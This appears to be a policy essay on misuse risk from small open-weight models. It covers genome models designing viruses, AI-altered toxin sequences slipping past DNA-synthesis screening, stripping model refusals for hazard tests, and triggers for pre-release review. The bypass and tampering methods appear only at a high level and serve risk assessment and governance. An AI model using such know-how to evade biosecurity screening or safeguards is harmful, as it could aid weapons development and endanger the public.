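Sceptics point out that a design does no harm while it exists only on a computer. Jordi García Ojalvo, a systems biologist at Pompeu Fabra University in Barcelona, told the Science Media Centre that he thinks the risk is lower than with ordinary language models, because researchers have to test the designed genomes one by one and few of them work. In the phage study, about 94% of the tested designs failed, even with expert fine-tuning and filtering. García Ojalvo also expects the amount of genetic data available to limit progress.

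Brian Hie, who leads the Stanford team, has a different argument for keeping Evo 2 open. Stanford University's *AI designs a novel E. coli killer* (2026) reports his view that existing pathogens are a greater risk than AI designs because they are easier to obtain and produce. He adds that tools like Evo 2 also help people defend against natural pandemics and deliberate attacks. His argument about existing pathogens is strong for an attacker with few resources, who would gain little from an untested design. It is weaker for a well-equipped laboratory that wants a pathogen existing vaccines and treatments can't stop, since there may be no such pathogen in nature.

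For a harmless target, the low success rate is also less reassuring than it looks, because each test is quick and safe. The phage team got 16 successes from only 285 tests. A comparable programme on a human pathogen would need many more tests, which would be dangerous, and some way to measure the effect on people. The main barrier is therefore the laboratory work, which a better model reduces only by proposing fewer bad designs.

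These models also pose less risk because few people can use them, but that number is growing. Harvard's Belfer Center considers lowered barriers the most immediate misuse risk, because chatbots and open biological tools can together help users search the literature and troubleshoot their work. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) found that agents based on language models can carry out the first steps of using such tools. Those steps fall well short of designing anything, and the paper calls for further testing of agents' design abilities. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience predicts that people will soon ask biology questions of an agent that runs a set of specialist tools and explains the results.

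A small chatbot may know too little biology to be dangerous, and a genome model may be too hard for a beginner to operate, but the chatbot could operate the genome model. Assessing each model alone before release could miss this risk, so testers of either kind should try it with the best freely available example of the other. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the industry group Frontier Model Forum, concentrates on tools that contribute materially to work such as biological design and engineering, especially when agents use them.

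DNA synthesis is the last barrier before the laboratory. Few people can make long stretches of DNA themselves, so most order them from specialist companies. Many of these companies screen orders for dangerous sequences, usually with software that checks for similarity to known threats. A model that generates new sequences could evade this screening by greatly changing a protein's sequence while keeping its function.

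In 2025, Microsoft researchers used AI protein-design tools to produce altered versions of toxic proteins and checked whether screening software would flag them. Some versions got through, and the researchers worked with the software's developers on patches that improved detection. They ran the test entirely on computers, so it did not show whether the altered proteins would have been toxic.

The result weakens the sceptics' case but doesn't overturn it. Screening is one of the few safeguards that still works after a developer has published a model's weights, and companies can update it when someone finds a gap. However, screening is voluntary for many suppliers, and a patch protects only orders checked with the updated software. DNA screening also doesn't cover chemicals like those MegaSyn proposed, for which the equivalent barrier is control over the ingredients.

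## Estimating how many people can run the model

A small model may help each person who misuses it less than a large one would, but many more people can run it on their own machines. Total risk can therefore rise even while the risk per user falls. A simple formula shows how:

extra incidents = N × s × (p₁ − p₀)

N is the number of people who run the model, and s is the share of them who would try to misuse it. Such a person succeeds with probability p₀ without the model and p₁ with it, so p₁ − p₀ is the uplift.

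Suppose one user in 100,000 would misuse a model. Ten million users would include about 100 such people, while 10,000 users would have a (1 − 1/100,000)^10,000, or about 90%, chance of including none. If a small model with 10 million users raises each misuser's chance of success by one percentage point, it leads to one extra incident on average. A large model that raises the chance by ten points but has only 10,000 users leads to 0.01. The small model therefore causes 100 times as many extra incidents, even though it gives each misuser a tenth of the help. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody knows the true value of s, the share of users who would misuse a model.

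### Harms that need rare skills

The formula treats misusers as interchangeable, which is wrong for the worst harms. Making a biological weapon takes laboratory skill, materials and patience. If one would-be misuser in 1,000 has all three, the expected number of such people among 10 million users is 0.1, down from 100 would-be misusers overall. For the others, p₁ stays close to zero, and their separate partial progress doesn't add up to a finished weapon.

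A skilled and determined person can rent a large machine for as long as the work takes and run the strongest open model available, so a small model that runs on their graphics card at home gives them little except convenience.

This would change if a small model could teach the missing skill, because that would raise p₁ for many people at once. Until then, reach matters most for harms that need little skill, such as fraud and harassment. The clearest case so far involves image generators rather than language models. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for creating synthetic child sexual abuse images.

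### Who owns the hardware

Valve, which runs the online game store Steam, publishes a monthly survey of its users' computers. In November 2026, 35.01% had a graphics card with 8 GB of memory, 20.81% had 12 GB, 17.07% had 16 GB and 2.32% had 24 GB, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Az RTX 5070 lett a legnépszerűbb videókártya* (2026). tbreak's *Steam Hardware Survey* reported much higher shares for the larger cards in July, with 25.9% for 16 GB and 5.43% for 24 GB.

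Gamers are unlikely to have given up that many high-memory cards in four months. GRYOnline.pl's *Zmiana warty na Steamie* suggests that Valve changed how it sorts cards by memory. HotHardware had already suspected a quirk in the July survey, because older and cheaper cards tend to dominate on Steam. Tom's Hardware's *Valve says it misreported VRAM capacity on some graphics cards* explains that Valve had acknowledged errors in its memory figures earlier in the year. The November results are probably more accurate, but using the July and November results as a range is safer.

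For each card size, the table below gives the combined share for that size and all larger ones. The model sizes are proportional to card memory, based on Epoch AI's estimate that a 24 GB card holds about 28 billion parameters. The last column assumes that one owner in 20 runs the model and that one user in 100,000 misuses it.

| Card memory | Largest model that fits | Share of PCs, July | Share of PCs, November | Expected misusers per 100 million PCs |
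|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 GB or more | about 9 billion | 70% | 75% | 35–38 |
| 12 GB or more | about 14 billion | 44% | 40% | 20–22 |
| 16 GB or more | about 19 billion | 31% | 19% | 10–16 |
| 24 GB | about 28 billion | 5% | 2% | 1–3 |

The sums leave out less common sizes, such as 10 GB and 32 GB, so the true shares are somewhat higher. In July, 51.42% of the surveyed PCs had at least 10 GB, seven percentage points more than the combined share with 12, 16 or 24 GB.

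Only a few per cent of gaming PCs can currently run the strongest small models, which have 27 to 31 billion parameters, at full speed. A model with half as many parameters would fit on 8 to 17 times as many PCs. Under the Densing Law, the number of parameters needed for abilities that depend mostly on reasoning halves in about three and a half months, so these abilities can reach far more people without anyone buying a new card. However, the hardware people own may be getting less suitable for running models. Gaming PCs shifted back towards older cards and less memory in October, which HardverFokusz.hu linked to rising prices.

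gpt-oss-20b can run without a suitable graphics card. In November 37.38% of the surveyed PCs had 32 GB of ordinary memory, enough to hold the model's 12.8 GiB. It would run more slowly this way, but it uses only 3.6 billion parameters per token, so the speed could still be tolerable. By that standard, well over a third of gaming PCs could run it.

Steam's figures are a poor guide to other devices. Gamers tend to own better graphics cards than other people, and 93.57% of Steam users run Windows, so the survey includes few Apple laptops. In those laptops, the processor and graphics chip share memory, so some can hold larger models than a typical gaming card can. Phones can hold smaller models. Hunyuan 4B, which came within a point of gpt-oss-20b on GPQA Diamond in Epoch AI's data, would take up about 2 GB at 4 bits per parameter.

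### What a download counts

Most people who could run a model at home never do. The nearest public measure of actual use is the number of downloads from Hugging Face. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 open language models. Those with fewer than 10 billion parameters accounted for about 75% of downloads, including 33.8% for models with 7 to 9 billion. Most downloads are therefore of models smaller than gpt-oss-20b, and much smaller than the models that come closest to recent frontier models in capability.

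Size alone doesn't determine how popular a model is. Lambert and Brand compared each model's downloads with a target for its size, and some large models, including gpt-oss-120b, reached roughly 17 to 20 times their targets.

Counts that cover every kind of model on Hugging Face make small ones look even more dominant. Among models that declare a size, theCUBE Research attributes 83% of all-time downloads to those with under a billion parameters and about 1% to those above 100 billion. But many of the smallest models can't write text. Friedman's *Reading Hugging Face's Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets* lists all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which turns sentences into lists of numbers so that software can compare them, as the most downloaded model of July 2026. It had 255.4 million downloads, 9.1% of the total for the top 3,000 models.

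The mean size of downloaded models can overstate the size of a typical download. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that the mean rose from 827 million parameters in 2023 to 20 billion in 2025, while the median rose only from 326 million to 406 million. A minority of very large models pulled up the mean.

Download counts can also overstate or understate the number of people who run a model. Lambert and Brand count any request for a model's files, including requests from automated tests, bots, and users who fetch the same model repeatedly, which inflates the totals for small models in particular. On the other hand, a company can download a model once and serve it to thousands of people. Some users also get their copies elsewhere, such as from the Chinese site ModelScope or the library run by Ollama, a popular program for running models at home.

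The estimated number of users can be large even after download counts are heavily discounted. Six Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters had 32.9 million downloads in February 2026, about as many as all the models from six other organisations combined. If 99% of those downloads came from automated systems and repeat users, about 329,000 people would remain. If one in 100,000 of them were a misuser, there would be about three misusers from one month's downloads of one model family.

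### Modified copies and open servers

Thousands of modified copies of text models with disabled safeguards are in circulation, but their number is a weak measure of how many people use them. Hugging Face (2026) reports that about half of all models on its site have fewer than 200 downloads, while the top 200 models account for 49.6% of all downloads. One widely used modified copy therefore matters more than a thousand that nobody downloads. The useful figures for a release decision are the download counts of the most popular modified copies, sorted by model size and compared with those of the original models.

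General counts of fine-tuned models can't show how many people can run the model. Lambert and Brand's count includes harmless adaptations and excludes re-uploads in GGUF and MLX, two formats that people commonly use to run models at home. Excluding these re-uploads makes sense for studying who builds on whose work, but they include some of the copies that matter most for private use.

People without suitable hardware can also use a model that someone else runs at home, if the owner has left the server open to the internet by mistake or on purpose. If one of them misuses the model, the evidence may point to the owner. Internet scans can find these servers, but an open server isn't evidence of misuse, and it may have no outside users or hundreds.

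### Hosted models reach more people

Cheap hosting is the best objection to the idea that small models have unusually wide reach. Anyone with a phone and a means of payment can use an open model that is too large for their own machine. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* cites a Mozilla report which found that the cost of running open models fell by a factor of 6 to 50 in three years.

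Customers of hosting companies seem to prefer larger models. *State of AI* (2026) examined traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many hosts, and found that models with fewer than 15 billion parameters were losing share. But OpenRouter can't observe people running models at home, so total use of small models may still have grown.

Unlike a private machine, a hosted service can block misuse. Suppose a host stops 90% of the people who try to misuse a model. Its 10 million customers would then add as much risk as one million private users, if the two groups were otherwise alike. But s could be higher among private users, because someone planning a crime has an extra reason to avoid a host, even though most people who run models privately have innocent reasons. Some hosts also monitor very little, and a rented server that the customer controls is much like a private machine.

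Releasing a small model therefore adds the most reach when people could previously get an ability only through a monitored service. If they already run an equally capable model at home, N hardly changes. A developer should estimate how many people would gain private access to the ability for the first time, instead of counting everyone whose computer can run the model.

### Counting the benefits as well

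When more people can run a model, more people also get the benefits of open weights, including privacy. A small software company, for example, can search its code for flaws without sending the code to anyone or paying for each scan. Casper and colleagues credit the release of DeepSeek-R1 with enabling independent safety research on a model near the frontier. Özcan and colleagues cite nearly 150,000 open generative AI projects on the code-sharing site GitHub in 2024, almost twice as many as a year earlier, and a surge of contributors from Asia, Africa and Latin America.

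The formula can include these benefits. Let b be the value of the model to an ordinary user, beyond what other models already provide, and H the damage from one incident:

net benefit = N × [(1 − s) × b − s × (p₁ − p₀) × H]

If b is $20, 10 million users gain about $200 million in total. With the earlier values (one user in 100,000 misuses the model, and the uplift is one percentage point), the release leads to one extra incident. The release does more good than harm if that incident costs less than about $200 million. Most online frauds cost far less, but a pandemic would cost far more.

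N multiplies both the benefit and the harm, so if the other values stay the same, more users can't turn a beneficial release into a harmful one. But with more users, underestimating uplift does more harm. If the true uplift were five points instead of one, a model with 10,000 users would cause 0.005 incidents, and one with 10 million would cause five. A developer who expects millions of private users therefore needs much better evidence about uplift than one who expects a few thousand.

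## Choosing a trigger for closer review other than parameter count

A full review of a small model, with worst-case fine-tuning, good scaffolds and perhaps a trial with novices, can take months of skilled work. Developers release too many models to review them all this way, so they need an easily measured sign of which ones need a full review.

Such a trigger can be worth using even if it produces many false alarms. Reviewing a model is worthwhile if the chance that the review prevents a disaster is greater than the review's cost divided by the disaster's cost. If a review costs $200,000 and the disaster would cost $2 billion, that chance only has to exceed one in 10,000.

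| Possible trigger | Known before release? | Cost to check | What it misses | How a developer could game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | yes, roughly even before training | almost nothing | distillation, test-time compute, specialist models | build on someone else's model |
| General capability index | yes, once training ends | low | dangerous skills outside the index | train for the index's tests |
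| Hazard tests on the modified model | yes | from tens of dollars to millions | untested harms, later scaffolds | modify the model half-heartedly |
| Content of the training data | yes, but mainly to the developer | under 1% of training compute | abilities built from harmless data or supplied later | describe the data vaguely |
| Expected reach | only as a forecast | low | a rare, highly skilled misuser | count registered users and ignore downloads |
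| Size of the developer | yes | almost nothing | small companies and modified copies | release through a separate company |

### Training compute and the legal thresholds

The usual estimate of training compute is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Running the model on a token takes two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. For a mixture of experts, only the active parameters count. A dense model with 30 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore takes

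6 × 30 billion × 15 trillion = 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP

The lowest legal threshold is 10^23 FLOP, set by the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). A model above it normally counts as general-purpose if it generates language or turns text into images or video. The Commission's *General FAQ* describes this amount of compute as typical for a model with one billion parameters and a large dataset, which by the formula means about 17 trillion tokens. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* gives the guidelines' example of a model just below the threshold, with 3.8 billion parameters, 3.3 trillion tokens and 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

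The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk. Its developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The developer can argue that the model is less capable than its compute suggests. California's SB 53 applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP.

The 30-billion-parameter model's training compute is 27 times the first threshold, about a quarter of the second and less than 3% of the third. It would need 56 trillion training tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP and 556 trillion to reach 10^26. If it were a mixture-of-experts model with 3.6 billion active parameters, like gpt-oss-20b, training on 15 trillion tokens would take only 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP. In practice, these laws treat most capable small models as general-purpose but very few as potentially dangerous.

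### The argument over compute

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler made the best-known case for compute thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). More capable models tend to need more training compute, and a developer can estimate the amount before training starts. Outsiders can check it against records of chip use, and reducing it usually means accepting a weaker model. Heim and Koessler recommend compute only as a first filter for identifying models that need a closer look, not for deciding what precautions a model needs. According to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, the Commission favours compute for similar reasons, since it combines parameters and data in one number that developers can estimate.

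Sara Hooker, who then led research at the AI company Cohere, took the opposite view in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). Hooker mainly argues that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and keeps changing, because better data, further training and tools can improve a model with little extra training compute. A fixed compute threshold will therefore go out of date. Hooker prefers thresholds that change as the field does, combined with other measures of risk.

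Both sides accept that compute is an imperfect measure, and they disagree mainly about whether it is good enough for a first filter. It may be for the largest models, but Hooker has the better argument about small ones. GPT-4's estimated training compute is about twice the European threshold for systemic risk. Gemma 2 9B, which nearly matched GPT-4's June 2023 version a year later, took less than a twentieth of the threshold, so a filter based on compute would separate two models with similar capability. Heim and Koessler also count it as an advantage that compute thresholds exempt all but a few wealthy developers, but this is why the thresholds miss small models.

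Lowering the threshold over time would not solve this, because it would then cover a great many models. Suppose the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year. A threshold of 10^25 would have to drop to about 3.7 × 10^23 after three years to keep catching the same ability. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reports that by mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models at the 10^23 level, with another 126 possibly above it.

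The current complaint about the European threshold is that it catches too many models. Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in April, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, that tens of models would pass 10^25 within months, and that the Commission had not committed to an update despite requests from experts and governments. Raising the threshold would keep attention on the frontier but leave small models even further below it.

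Getting the number right also matters more now. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to inspect general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

### Compute that the count leaves out

Distillation makes training compute a weaker measure because a student model benefits from its teacher's training without repeating it. DeepSeek's fine-tuning of its 32-billion-parameter student took at most 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP by the formula, one-fortieth of the lowest European threshold.

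European rules on modified models would not cover this either. The Commission's FAQ says that someone who modifies a model takes on a provider's duties only if the change uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the 30-billion-parameter example, a third is 9 × 10^23 FLOP, about 360 times what DeepSeek used, and removing a model's refusals takes far less compute.

The EU may have a partial answer. According to DLA Piper's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the guidelines count the original model's compute towards a distilled model's total. If so, a student model trained with 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP and distilled from a teacher trained with 2 × 10^25 would exceed the systemic-risk threshold, even though it fits on one graphics card. Muse Glimmer's legal status could then depend more on its teacher's compute than on its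 own. But this relies on a law firm's reading of non-binding guidelines, and on the developer disclosing which model was the teacher.

Test-time compute is harder to include because the user supplies it after release. At the rate Inkling 2 Mini used tokens in Artificial Analysis's tests, 1,000 attempts at a task would take about 1.6 × 10^18 FLOP. That is less than a millionth of the training compute in the 30-billion-parameter example, so adding it would barely change the total, even if the extra attempts greatly improved the results.

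### New York's clause on distilled models

New York briefly had a law that addressed distillation. The original Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, defined a frontier model as one that took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million in compute. The text published by the New York State Senate also included any model distilled from such a model, if the distilled model's compute cost more than $5 million.

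Hochul had signed on the condition that legislators would amend the act. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes the governor's objection that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the amended version, signed on 27 March 2026, brought the act close to California's law and removed the clause on distilled models. The current text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* covers only general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations. That total includes any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning by the developer, but the text doesn't mention a teacher model's compute. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

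The repealed clause would have covered less than it seemed to. If an H100 processor performs 4 × 10^14 operations a second in practice, the 30-billion-parameter model would take about 1.9 million hours of chip time. That costs $3.8 million at $2 an hour and $5.6 million at $3 an hour, so whether the clause covered the model could depend on the hourly price of chips. Fine-tuning an existing small model on a teacher's answers costs thousands of dollars, and the clause probably would not have covered it.

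The definition had gaps too. It covered any "supervised learning technique" that used a larger model's output to train a smaller one "with similar or equivalent capabilities". A developer could have argued that the smaller model was weaker than the larger one, or that on-policy distillation was not supervised learning. Still, the clause applied to a small model because of where its abilities came from, which neither state's law now does.

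One provision of the amended act would be useful in a rule for small models. It lets a developer leave out the risk from information only if people can already get it in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model. A developer therefore can't excuse a model's dangerous answers by pointing to another model that gives them. This avoids the problem with marginal risk, in which each release makes the next one look harmless.

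### General capability indices

A general index measures capability, which compute only approximates, and costs little to run compared with training. The EU AI Act allows for this in Annex XIII, which lists criteria for designating a model as a systemic risk below the compute threshold. The criteria include benchmark results, how easily the model learns new tasks, its autonomy and the tools it can use.

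The annex is less useful for small models than it looks because the EU AI Act defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. A small model that stays a year behind the frontier would never meet this definition, even if last year's frontier models were dangerous.

A better trigger would compare a small model with a fixed reference, such as the weakest earlier model that its developer considered too dangerous to release openly. The comparison has to use the same tests for both. A law with a trigger of 30 on the Artificial Analysis index would have flagged Muse Glimmer in August 2026 and cleared it in November, only because the index had changed.

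Özcan and colleagues describe a model that such a reference would have flagged. In 2025 Anthropic warned that its closed model Claude Opus 4 might carry a high risk of helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. DeepSeek's updated R1, which anyone could download, scored higher than Claude Opus 4 on a combined capability benchmark. But flagging R1 could have been a false alarm, because without fine-tuning it did slightly worse on biology tests than the altered gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI judged to be below its danger threshold.

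A model's score on an index can be a reason to test it in biology or cybersecurity, but it can't replace those tests. The index may miss specialized training in a dangerous field, and developers can train models for the tests it includes.

### Hazard tests as a trigger

Testing the model without its safeguards is the most direct of the six options. Casper and colleagues list the need for better tampering evaluations among 16 open technical problems for open-weight models, and consider such tests necessary for judging the real risk. Fine-tuning is one way to alter a model for such a test. Tse and colleagues also list steering its internal processing, editing particular parameters, removing parts of it and merging it with another model.

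A full set of these tests is itself the closer review, so it can't also serve as an inexpensive trigger for it, but a short version can. The tester removes the model's refusals, which costs tens of dollars, and runs a few dozen questions on laboratory troubleshooting and a few pairs of flawed and repaired software files in the best public scaffold. If the results come near those of a model that a developer has already judged too dangerous to release openly, the full review begins.

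A short test misses whatever its designers didn't include, and a better scaffold can make its results outdated, as AISLE's scanner did for gpt-oss-20b. A developer who wants a low score can also fine-tune the model carelessly or give it too few attempts. The best protection is to have an outsider with full access to the weights do the fine-tuning and testing.

Tse and colleagues add that old results no longer count after a material change in the training data, post-training methods, design, tool use or form of release, and that the developer should then re-test the affected abilities. Under this rule, the developer of Inkling 2 Mini could not rely only on tests of its larger counterpart, because the small model was the first in the family to run its layers more than once.

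### The content of the training data

A developer can search its training data for dangerous material long before release. This should take no more compute than O'Brien and colleagues' filtering, which used under 1% of the training compute. A simple trigger would be to review any model whose developer included, or deliberately collected, material on pathogens, toxins or software exploits. Of the six options, only this one works equally well for chatbots and genome models. Annex XIII also mentions "biological sequences" as a type of input the Commission should consider.

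Clean training data is weaker evidence that a model is safe than dangerous data is that it is risky. Casper and colleagues find that filtering out an entire field of science seems to give lasting protection, while filtering out a niche topic or a tendency, such as toxic language, does not. They also leave open whether dangerous abilities can develop from data that passes a filter. A developer should therefore use the content of the data to add models to the review list, not to remove them.

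Outsiders know much less about the data. European rules help a little, because even developers of open models have to publish a summary of their training content. Mondaq's *European Commission releases mandatory template for public disclosure of AI training data* explains that developers must state whether they used synthetic data from other AI models and, if so, name those models. This would answer one of the main questions about a distilled model's lineage. But developers have to list only the top 10% of website domain names, and smaller companies list fewer, so a small collection of virology papers could easily be missing.

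### Expected reach

Annex XIII makes a model's reach a separate reason for review. The Commission may consider how many registered end-users a model has, and it presumes a high impact on the market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access. A small model can therefore enter the stricter category without matching the capabilities of frontier models, because the annex covers models with equivalent "capabilities or an impact".

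Open-weight models rarely have registered users. Someone who downloads gpt-oss-20b and runs it at home doesn't sign up for anything, so criteria based on user numbers, which should apply best to small open models, are almost impossible to measure for them. Download counts are the obvious substitute, but they can be wrong by a factor of a hundred. They also come too late, because the developer has to decide whether a model needs closer review before anyone has downloaded it.

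The developer can forecast how widely a model will be used from downloads of its last model of a similar size and the number of computers with enough memory to run the new one. This forecast can be too low, because someone else may post a compressed 4-bit copy that fits on graphics cards the developer had ruled out. For a model meant for laptops and ordinary graphics cards, it is safer to assume wide use.

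Reach is a weak indicator of harms that need rare skills. It is most useful as a reason to test for fraud and harassment.

### Rules aimed at the developer

The last option is to review everything that certain companies release. California and New York already apply their strictest duties to developers that have trained a frontier model and that, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Checking this takes minutes, and including affiliates makes it harder for a company to avoid the duties by setting up a subsidiary.

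But the test covers the model as well as the developer. A covered company must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model, and its risk assessments concern frontier models too. When the same company distils a small model from its flagship and posts the weights, the new model falls below 10^26 operations and the reporting duty doesn't apply. A rule could close this gap by covering every open-weight release from a company that has trained a frontier model. Such companies already have the staff and the tests, so checking a small model would add little to their costs.

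This would still miss cheap models from other companies, such as Weibo's VibeThinker-1.5B, and copies that individuals post with the refusals removed. It would also give large companies an incentive to have partners release small models.

The US federal government has not published the criteria for its voluntary pre-release testing, so it isn't publicly known whether small open models are included.

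### Zones and tiers

Two of the proposals already mentioned combine several of these signs. Tse and colleagues' November 2026 framework sorts open-weight releases into three zones. Developers can publish the weights in the green zone, where the remaining risk is acceptable even for copies that someone has maliciously modified. They restrict or stage access in the yellow zone and suspend the release in the red zone. The framework sets the danger level lower for open models than for closed ones but doesn't specify by how much. Tse and colleagues ask developers to weigh the model's abilities, who might misuse it, where people will run it and how well society could cope.

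This approach is better than a size limit because it evaluates the modified model. Its weakness for small models is that the amount of testing depends on how far a model is from the frontier. Models that beat the best closed ones get the most intensive checks, models level with them get standard ones, and those well below get a simplified evaluation. If small models stay a year behind and the frontier models of late 2026 are dangerous, the small models of late 2027 would be equally capable but would still get the simplified evaluation. Measuring the distance from a fixed danger level instead would solve this without changing the three zones.

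Özcan and colleagues also propose basing a model's openness on its demonstrated safety. Most models could stay fully open. For those above a safety threshold, they suggest either verified access for qualified researchers, as medical databases such as the UK Biobank already provide, or a protected environment where researchers can work with a model without receiving its weights. They still use parameter count as a rough way to separate advanced models from the rest.

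Using size is reasonable if it only determines the order in which models are reviewed. A developer with 20 models might start with the largest, but it should at least look at the smallest models' data and run the short hazard test on them before ruling them out.

### Two models, six indicators

gpt-oss-20b and Evo, a genome model with 7 billion parameters, show how much the choice of indicator matters. Here Evo means the version that researchers fine-tuned to design phages. Where nobody has run a test on Evo, the results for the 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2 have to stand in for it. By parameter count, Evo is the safer of the two, at a third of the size.

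OpenAI used a little over 210,000 H100-hours to train gpt-oss-20b. At 4 × 10^14 operations a second, that is about 3 × 10^23 FLOP. Even at the processor's theoretical limit of roughly 10^15, the total would be under 8 × 10^23. The model therefore counts as general-purpose in the EU but is far below the threshold for systemic risk. Evo took about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP and generates DNA instead of language, so it falls outside the EU guidelines' usual definition of a general-purpose model. A trigger based on these compute thresholds would not lead to closer review of either model.

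On general indices, gpt-oss-20b matched frontier models from 8 to 15 months earlier. It was weaker overall than o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be below its High threshold in biology, so its general scores raised no alarm at release. Evo can't be scored on these tests. When a score is missing, reviewers should check the other indicators, because a missing score is easy to mistake for a reassuring one.

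Nobody has published a worst-case test of gpt-oss-20b. The best substitutes are OpenAI's results for the larger model, which fell short of High capability, and the protein study in which the smaller model produced toxin-like sequences less than half as often. Both are mildly reassuring about biological risk. The evidence about Evo is more direct. Its phage designs led to 16 working viruses, with the help of experts and filtering software. Retraining Evo 2 for less than an hour also undid part of the protection gained by leaving viruses that infect humans out of its training data. Critics of Evo 2's developers found the restored abilities weak, but the evidence is enough to justify a review by specialists.

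Using training data as the trigger leads to the same result. OpenAI filtered hazardous biology out of gpt-oss-20b's training data, though it is doubtful how well this worked, and didn't build the model for a dangerous field. Evo, by contrast, was trained on genomes and fine-tuned on viral ones.

Ranking models by reach reverses the order and puts gpt-oss-20b above Evo, because far more people can use gpt-oss-20b than know what to do with a DNA sequence, although chatbots that operate biological tools may change that. A rule aimed at large developers would also cover OpenAI's model but not Evo, which came from a research institute and a university.

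Each model therefore meets two of the six criteria, and they have none in common. Neither would be reviewed under a rule that required a majority of the criteria, or under an average in which Evo's very small reach offset its ability to design viruses. Clearly meeting one criterion should be enough to start a review, and that criterion should determine what the reviewers examine.

For gpt-oss-20b, the triggers for closer review are how many people can use the model and who made it. The review should concentrate on harms that need little skill and on the model's ability to find software flaws when given a good scaffold. It should also include the worst-case fine-tuning that OpenAI did only on the larger model. The model would probably have passed in August 2025, and testing it would have taken OpenAI little extra work, since it had already built the tests.

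Reviewing Evo requires biologists to retrain and probe it, and to test it with an agent that can explain the results to a non-expert. Caution would also have held back little legitimate work, because Evo has a small audience and most of the people with a good use for it work in laboratories that its developer could identify and vet. The developer could have given them the weights first and decided about everyone else after the review.
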